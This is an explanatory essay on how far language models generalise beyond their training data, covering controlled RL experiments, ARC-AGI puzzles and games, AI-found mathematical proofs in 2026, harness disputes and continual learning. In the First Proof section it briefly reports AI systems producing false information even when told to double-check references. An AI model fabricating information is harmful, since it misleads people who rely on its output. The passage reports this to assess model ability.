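In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took tasks that language models did well and changed one usual assumption in each. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 15 + 26 is 42 rather than 41. A model that understands carrying should be able to adjust, but one that has mostly learned familiar sums will get many of the new ones wrong. GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the originals.

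If a model makes more mistakes when arithmetic is switched from base 10 to base 9, this suggests that practice with base 10 accounted for some of its original success. It doesn't show that the model had only memorised answers, since most people would also make more mistakes in base 9. Tests that alter familiar tasks also become less informative over time, because developers can train later models on the altered tasks too.

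In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers controlled part of what models practiced by using reinforcement learning to train them on separate mathematical skills. They then tested the models on problems that required two of those skills together. The models often solved more than 69% of the single-skill problems, but models that had mastered both skills almost always failed when a solution had to combine them. Training improved results on combined problems only when the skills were closely related. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

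*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) extends the design to programming and gives examples of the milder steps. One step extends a known skill, such as going from hexagons to octagons. Another combines skills that the model practised separately, such as simulating a ball that bounces off both boxes and rotating obstacles.

These experiments predate the mathematical results of 2026, so they are poor evidence about what the best models can do now. The researchers knew what the models were trained on during reinforcement learning, but they didn't know everything in the pretraining text, so a success might have come from an example there.

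### Training small models from scratch

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, closed this gap by controlling all the data their models were trained on. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has. They trained small models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo from the numbers of each kind. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

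To tell new abilities from greater consistency, researchers let a model try each problem 128 times and checked whether it succeeded at least once. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 50 will probably pass this test, and it will still pass if reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 40 out of 50. If a model fails all 128 attempts before reinforcement learning and passes afterwards, it has probably gained a new ability.

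Each model then practised on 200,000 further problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, practice made the first attempt more reliable but did not improve results when models had 128 attempts. Models that practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could previously solve only occasionally, did up to 42% better with 128 attempts, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Models that practised on the hardest problems gained little, because they produced almost no correct solutions for the training to reinforce.

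A second experiment tested whether skill in one setting carried over to another, such as from counting animals in a zoo to counting teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second. Half of the reinforcement learning then took place in the second setting. When that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve its longer problems. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

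So reinforcement learning did produce abilities that pretraining had not, but only by building on simple ones the model already had. Other experiments support this but differ on how much a model needs to start with. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models with the component skills learned new combinations and outperformed their earlier versions even over 512 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the component skills were not enough. Models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had mastered the parts only separately gained nothing from the same practice.

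Whether a model can solve a new problem depends on how the steps are arranged as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Their models solved games with more numbers than in training, and with new arrangements of steps. The models learned balanced solutions first, such as (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24. They kept having trouble with solutions nested to the right, such as 8 ÷ (3 − (8 ÷ 3)) = 24, even when easier solutions had the same depth.

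The 1% threshold is hard to apply to a frontier model because Zhang and his colleagues did not vary the share of relevant data separately from the amount. Few subjects make up 1% of everything written, so if the share matters, frontier models may be unable to build on what they know about most subjects. But 1% came to about 100 million tokens in this experiment. If the amount matters more, a model trained on ten trillion tokens would need only 0.001% of its data to be about a subject, and a great many subjects would qualify. Either way, the experiment suggests that a model with no relevant experience would not acquire a skill just by practising it.

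### Hidden puzzles

Researchers can't control what a frontier model has read, but they can test it on problems they have kept secret. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, takes this approach with grid puzzles. Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of coloured grids and an extra grid without a partner. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the extra grid. In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines crossing a black background, and the second is the same except that yellow fills every area the lines completely enclose. The test-taker has to work this out from the grids, without instructions that mention lines or enclosed areas.

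People find the ARC-AGI puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles in the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle tested from the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, without training.

On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024. Scores jumped when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at the end of 2024. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in early 2025, the same kind of model solved only a few per cent of it. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. A harness that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers raised its score from 31% to 54%, at almost forty times the cost per puzzle.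 By mid-2026, the best systems scored above 90% on both tests.

Chollet and his colleagues accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat unlike their training data. But in January 2026 they concluded that performance still depended on how well a model's training covered the subject. They had noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the test used only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. The private puzzles were still new to it, but they resembled the public ones enough for training on those to help. The researchers could not tell how much it had helped, or whether developers had included the material on purpose.

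Two very small networks do well on such puzzles, though neither can hold a conversation or write a program. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and no general pretraining, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and starts from scratch on every puzzle, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Solving unfamiliar grid puzzles is therefore not enough to show general intelligence, though the low scores on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that harder puzzles require more.

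People, like models, rely heavily on what they already know, as Dubey's experiment with the disguised platform game showed. Chollet and his colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they say that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. The difference is probably one of degree, and scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer measure it. ARC Prize has moved on to the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

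In June 2026, the First Proof project applied the same method to research mathematics. It used ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, and specialists marked the answers. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best of the four systems solved six or seven. According to *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Gulf News), the systems also produced false information even when told to double-check their references. Six out of ten is already a lot for systems that are said to only repeat their training data, and models improved greatly over the following months.

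### Solutions to open problems

Open problems are an even stricter test than secret ones, because nobody knows the answer. In one of the most surprising results, OpenAI claims to have found the mathematical limit on how fast square matrices, which are grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, says that researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.37 by 2024. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers, and many experts expected the limit to be 2.

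In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best. The proof uses a simpler problem, checking whether a list contains any repeated item. If an exponent below 9/4 were possible, one could combine the circuits that check many separate lists into a single circuit smaller than the smallest one that can do the job. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number than that anyone could prove an exponent above 2.

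The argument also contained a discovery that OpenAI had not announced. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that it gave a new minimum size for the circuits that check a list, and that this minimum grows faster than the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that earlier minimums for general circuits had grown only in proportion to the input, and Williams said the problem had been almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. Zamir thinks this result may matter more than the one about matrices, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

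The other result, which Anthropic published on December 2, is a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem constructed by its model Claude. An invariant subspace is a smaller space that a transformation maps into itself, such as the axis of a spinning globe. In any finite number of dimensions above one, every linear transformation with complex coordinates has an invariant subspace besides the trivial cases of the single point zero and the whole space. For decades nobody knew whether the same was true of bounded transformations in a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space. Claude constructed one that has only the trivial invariant subspaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the machine-checked proof and confirmed that its formal statement matches the original problem.

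The published paper shows where some of the ideas came from. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on November 5, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which must stay in place under every transformation that commutes with the original one (gives the same result in either order). Finding a transformation without hyperinvariant subspaces is easier, because it can still have invariant ones. Both constructions build the transformation from blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks separate, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. Claude had the proof by November 14.

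### New ideas or new combinations

The answers in such results lie outside the training distribution, but the type of task does not, because developers train models to prove theorems. By the grades of novelty used for the household robot, the counterexample looks like a new combination or modification of known parts. One of those parts was about a month old, and Claude read it while working on the problem, so the proof also depended on in-context learning.

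Some mathematicians see the same pattern more widely. In September, before either of these results, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI was extending what mathematicians can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore. El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026) also quotes Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University, who pointed out that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, followed an approach that other mathematicians had been developing for years.

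A model can also succeed by searching on a scale that people can't match. In July a Claude model disproved the almost 90-year-old Jacobian conjecture by finding a formula that violates it. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that we learn "essentially nothing" from this, because there are a great many such formulas and machines can check them easily, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. His objection doesn't apply to the matrix result, because trying out methods can't show that every possible method needs an exponent of at least 9/4. The model had to find a general argument.

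The matrix result is also hard to explain as a repetition of what experts had written, since many of them expected a different answer, although October's faster method had made 9/4 a natural candidate. If experts who know a field's literature think a proof is out of reach and a model then finds one, the proof is probably far from anything in that literature. Expert surprise is a rough measure of that distance, but it can be used for any result, whereas "merely recombining" has no agreed meaning.

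Better tests are possible in principle. A developer could remove a line of research from the training data and see whether the model rediscovers it, as Zhang and his colleagues did on a small scale when they removed a setting from theirs. This would be expensive for a frontier model, and the removed ideas might still appear in papers on other subjects. A cheaper test would use the problems a model failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems before its October release and that the model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, so most of the attempts must have failed. With the full list of problems, outsiders could check whether the model succeeded mainly in fields with a large literature. If it did just as well in sparsely studied fields, that would be evidence against the claim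 that performance depends on coverage.

Chollet and his colleagues wrote in January that AI could reliably automate tasks provided that its training data covered the subject well and there was a way to check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other field. The year's mathematical results far exceeded most people's expectations, but they came in the kind of field where, on this account, AI should succeed. The results are weaker evidence of how well AI can do tasks that meet neither condition, and the models that tried to load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar room did very badly.

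Progress has been uneven even within mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, after examining about 10 billion billion curves. All the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks that settling whether ranks have a limit would take a "genuine new idea", and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

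The search shows that a large effort with AI can produce records without producing a new theory, even where answers are easy to check. But people haven't found the missing idea either, so the search doesn't show that they have an ability models lack. The technique has also advanced. Elkies's surface was the only useful one known for almost twenty years, but since August Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several others.

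## How models do in unfamiliar games with no stated goal

A mathematical problem states what counts as a solution, so the 2026 results in mathematics show what models can do when they know the goal. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC grid puzzles, consists of 135 small video games with no instructions or stated goal, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, but by September GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score.

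### The games

The foundation set up its own studio, whose designers made each game by hand. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper on the benchmark, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't help.

In a game called cd82, the player has to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the corner of the screen. Nobody tells the player that the shape is a bucket or that the pattern is a target. The games have code names because descriptive ones would give away part of the answer. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

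The designers assumed only the basic knowledge of objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents that Chollet recommends for comparing machines with people. The games therefore contain no letters or numbers, and green never means "go". The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could play both and be no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

The designers also tried to prevent wins by luck. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program scored 12.58% by predicting which actions would change the screen and trying those. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, some of the preview games were too easy to beat by random search. For the full release, the designers aimed for games in which random play would win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed exceptions for the tutorials.

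Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies' servers receive them. The remaining 55 are for a prize competition, and hardly anyone has access to them. The designers gave the hidden games more varied rules than the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

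### The scoring rule and the human baseline

A player's score for a level depends on how many actions it took to finish:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

- *S* is the score for the level, up to a maximum of 115%.
- *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline.
- *a* is the number of actions the AI took.

If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the ratio is one tenth, which is squared to give a score of 1%. An AI that took 20 actions would score 25%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. In official tests, the foundation also stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so the AI in the first example would be stopped at about 50 actions and score nothing.

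Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%, for the game.

The rule counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one without lowering its score. Action efficiency therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, which is close to the experience term in Chollet's formula, but not how much computing the player uses.

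To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they finished. The designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarises this as "Humans score 100%". It means some people could finish every game, but a typical person could not. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

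The baseline has also changed. At launch it was the second-best of the ten testers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By late April it was roughly the median of the people who finished the level, which is an easier standard. If the second-best tester needed 10 actions and the median finisher 15, an AI that took 20 would score 25% on the old baseline and 56% on the new one. The foundation's September comparison of Astra with people also uses the median finisher. That median is still better than the typical tester's result, because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

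### From below 1% to 100%

The main results on the semi-private games are below. The launch figure comes from the April paper, and the other scores come from ARC Prize.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
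| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

Models that did well on the older grid puzzles did not always do well on the games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for a model that got less than a third of the marks on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 20, two smaller models, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and a little over 80% on ARC-AGI-2, but Inkling scored 2.6% on the games and Sonnet 72.4%. Some of that difference may come from the software harness around each model, which the table doesn't list.

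### How earlier models failed

ARC Prize records every game, including any reasoning the model shows. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what ARC Prize staff found in 160 replays of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They used AI coding tools to compare each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how it could help them win. By its fourth step in the bucket game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth, that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the target, and it scored zero.

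The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in Breakout. People also bring expectations to a new game, as Dubey's experiment with the disguised platform game showed, but these models were slow to give up expectations that didn't fit.

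Sometimes a model won a level without a correct explanation of why its actions worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

Opus tended to adopt a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it didn't stick with it. In a game about mirrored movement, for instance, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring and then went back to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

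A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, got further than earlier models and failed in a new way. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which it cleared three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

### How Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* highlights the notes that Astra kept while playing, written in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists in order the changes Astra planned to make to two coloured mechanisms. Another, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Notes like these let a model work out several moves ahead without trying each one on the screen. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had the facts but did not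 turn them into a plan.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra in July, before Astra did. ARC Prize thought Astra's notes were more precise and contained more information than Opus 5's.

In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run programs while it played. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one to fight, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to compare those predictions with what happened. ARC Prize does not compare these results directly with people's, because the human testers had no such tools.

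With the better harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, staff at the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, thought that an AI might finish a game but would need to explore much more than a person, so action efficiency would still separate the two. According to their report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, this is still true of brute-force methods but not of the best models. Once one of these models has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

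### The dispute over the two harnesses

OpenAI had complained about the test in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply. The official harness kept a record of the model's moves and replies but discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

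OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Poor memory may also explain some of the failures in the 160 replays. A model that can't remember why it rejected Tetris may well consider it again. But poor memory is less likely to explain Opus 4.7's habit of sticking to a wrong theory.

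The foundation kept the harness simple so that the test would measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who built software around it. In an earlier test, researchers at Duke University built a harness with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the technical paper lists as the researchers' targets, although The Decoder describes the first as known and the second as unfamiliar. The harness therefore helped with at least one new game, though very unreliably.

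Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he did not object to general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He granted that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

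In September the foundation therefore tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own methods of managing memory. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

The adapter preserves a model's reasoning from one request to the next. A request is a single call to the model, and each game takes many requests. ARC Prize doesn't say that the adapter also lets a model remember earlier attempts at the same game, which would be a serious flaw because the score is supposed to measure a first encounter.

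Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. She also notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

Her criticism of the comparison is right, but her headline is overstated. With the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models. With its memory settings turned on, GPT-5.6 reached only 38.3%, on public games that the technical paper describes as easier than the hidden ones. A score near 100% required good memory, but GPT-5.6 had it and still did much worse than Astra.

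Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which this harness keeps, while a model that reasons privately loses whatever it doesn't write down. If so, the standard harness partly measures how well a model records its reasoning for later use. That is a useful skill, and ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. But the human testers didn't have to do this, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people.

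Critics also questioned how OpenAI chose the number it advertised. Live Science reports that an early draft of the announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, not 99.9%. These two figures match the scores in ARC Prize's table for maximum and high reasoning effort. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed OpenAI's shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. OpenAI did advertise the best of six settings, but the worst scored 96.7%, so the choice added about three points at most.

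### Whether developers had prepared for the test

It matters more whether Astra was new to this kind of game. Developers can't train on the hidden games unless some have leaked, and ARC Prize's testing policy bars companies from keeping test data. But developers could have a model invent thousands of similar games, solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the earlier grid puzzles. It calls this domain-specific overfitting and says it would produce high scores without improving performance elsewhere.

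Scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months, while the benchmark was famous and OpenAI was studying it closely. This gives some reason to suspect that the improvement came partly from work targeted at the benchmark. The prize competition shows how much such work can raise scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a program that can run offline. The same team had won a mid-year prize with a system that ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open model writing Python code to play each game. Entrants can prepare for the format as much as they like, so a good score on hidden games doesn't by itself show broad ability.

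However, models would also be expected to improve rapidly if they had become better at learning in general. Astra's results in mathematics improved over the same months, and models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% soon afterwards. The models may all have trained on similar games or become more capable.

Success at other new games would help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI mentions that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is some evidence of wider ability, though the training data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. Without OpenAI's training records, nobody outside the company can tell whether ARC-AGI-3 was a new kind of task for Astra or new instances of a familiar one.

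### What kind of goal the games test

The technical paper lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. It calls goal-setting a "cornerstone of autonomy" and describes it as an agent deciding what to aim for based on "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". If the games tested this, Astra's score would be strong evidence that a model can set its own goals.

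But the designers fixed the goal of every game before anyone played it. A level ends when the player meets a condition the designers wrote into the program, and in the April version of the test, the opening instruction to each model included "Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what counts as winning. This is goal inference, the term used in the paper's conclusion. A player who ignored the target in the bucket game and painted a prettier pattern would be setting her own goal, and would score nothing.

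Players choose sub-goals along the way, such as finding out what a key does. ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.8 failed some levels because it committed to a "wrong" sub-goal. A sub-goal can be wrong in this sense only because the game has a fixed goal that it doesn't serve.

Inferring goals is still important, and it was one of the abilities critics said models lacked. The games test it in a simple form, since each has a single correct goal and the screen shows when the player has reached it. People's wishes are often vaguer and may change while someone is carrying them out.

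### What the scores support

The best models can now work out the rules and goal of a small unfamiliar world from a few dozen actions, without any change to their weights. Players can check their success in these games because they can see when a level ends, which meets one of Chollet's conditions. It is unclear whether the games also meet his other condition, that training covers the subject well. Either the best models trained on enough similar games to count as coverage, or they need less coverage than Chollet thought, which would make his claim much weaker.

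The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra matched people in the number of actions it needed but cost more. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The run also exceeded the $10,000 limit that the testing policy now sets for a single run. Computing prices may fall, and the human figure leaves out the cost of raising and educating a person, so this comparison is better evidence of what is practical today than of intelligence.

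The games are also much simpler than most settings where people learn. ARC Prize says their scope and format are tightly bounded, and their rules and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player may need to see an effect only once to learn it. Learning is harder when results vary, as when a cup slips from a robot's hand one time in five. A closed-ended game also has a definite finish, whereas scientists and parents get no signal that their work is complete.

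For these reasons, the foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. This is consistent with its position in April, when it published ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* and presented the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI had not arrived. If every general intelligence could learn these games, then a system that fails them is not generally intelligent, but passing them meets only one requirement. The foundation had also warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

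ARC Prize plans to replace its tests roughly once a year. It is considering what the next one should measure, and has mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and open-ended innovation. Open-ended innovation would be harder to score than a game, because a judge can't count the actions needed to reach a result that nobody specified in advance. But a test of it could come closer to measuring goal-setting than ARC-AGI-3 does, if its designers let the system choose what to make.

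## Whether models must keep learning after training

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game within a session, but playing doesn't change its weights. Unless the harness has stored notes, the model starts the next session with no record of the game. Some researchers think this keeps models from being generally intelligent. Others expect longer inputs and better notes to make up for it.

### Why a released model stays the same

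Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that chatbots seem to remember their users because the software stores facts about each user in a separate database, which the model can read like any other document. Keeping the model's weights fixed protects it from malicious users, who could otherwise teach it to be racist, and even from well-meaning ones, who would eventually make it forget its original training.

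Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things. For example, a network might have only two weights, both set to 1, and multiply each of its two inputs by its own weight, then add the results. In an old task, the inputs 1 and 1 correctly give 2. In a new task, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3, but they give 1. Training on the new task raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because its input is 0. The new task now works, but the old one gives 4.

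Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. But as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* points out, training on a new task does nothing to preserve performance on old ones. Protecting the old weights too strongly causes the opposite problem, because a network can't learn a new task if its weights can't change. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma.

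Training on both tasks together would have found the better weights, and developers often mix old data with new when they update a model. Mixing is slow and expensive if the old data include most of the internet. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

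The brain seems to avoid catastrophic forgetting by dividing learning between a fast system and a slow one. On the usual account, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that hardly overlap, so new memories don't overwrite old ones. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns gradually, more like an artificial network. According to *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a new memory stabilises soon after the event, and the hippocampus later replays it, particularly during sleep, which strengthens it and helps transfer it to the cortex. Replay may help for the same reason that mixing old data with new helps an artificial network, by letting the cortex absorb each memory a little at a time. This account is simplified, since many regions of the brain take part in storing memories.

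### The case that lasting learning is required

In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel notes that employers often say new staff take six months or more to be worth having, while they learn how the organisation fits together, how to work with their colleagues and which mistakes to avoid. A model that starts every session afresh does not accumulate this knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that this is a major obstacle.

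Patel doubts that notes can solve the problem. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the instrument to another beginner. The next student still can't play, however good the notes are. But models can also leave programs for later sessions, as they did in the humanoid robot test, and a working program is closer to a skill than to advice about one. His argument is therefore strongest for abilities that nobody can write down as instructions or code, such as judging which client is about to leave.

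In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and the AI researcher Khurram Javed argue more generally that training can't be enough. They say the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so whatever a system learns in advance is only an approximation that it has to keep updating.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also observes that developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training would make little sense if models would soon learn such skills on the job, as people do. But people who learn well on the job also go to school first, so the spending is only weak evidence about what developers expect.

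People with severe amnesia can still be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require the ability to form new memories. But they would find it very hard to learn a new profession. If general intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, it should include jobs that take months to learn. A general intelligence then needs some way to retain and use what it learns over many months, though not necessarily by changing its weights. GPT-5 scored zero for this ability in Hendrycks's ten-category test.

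### Whether context and notes could be enough

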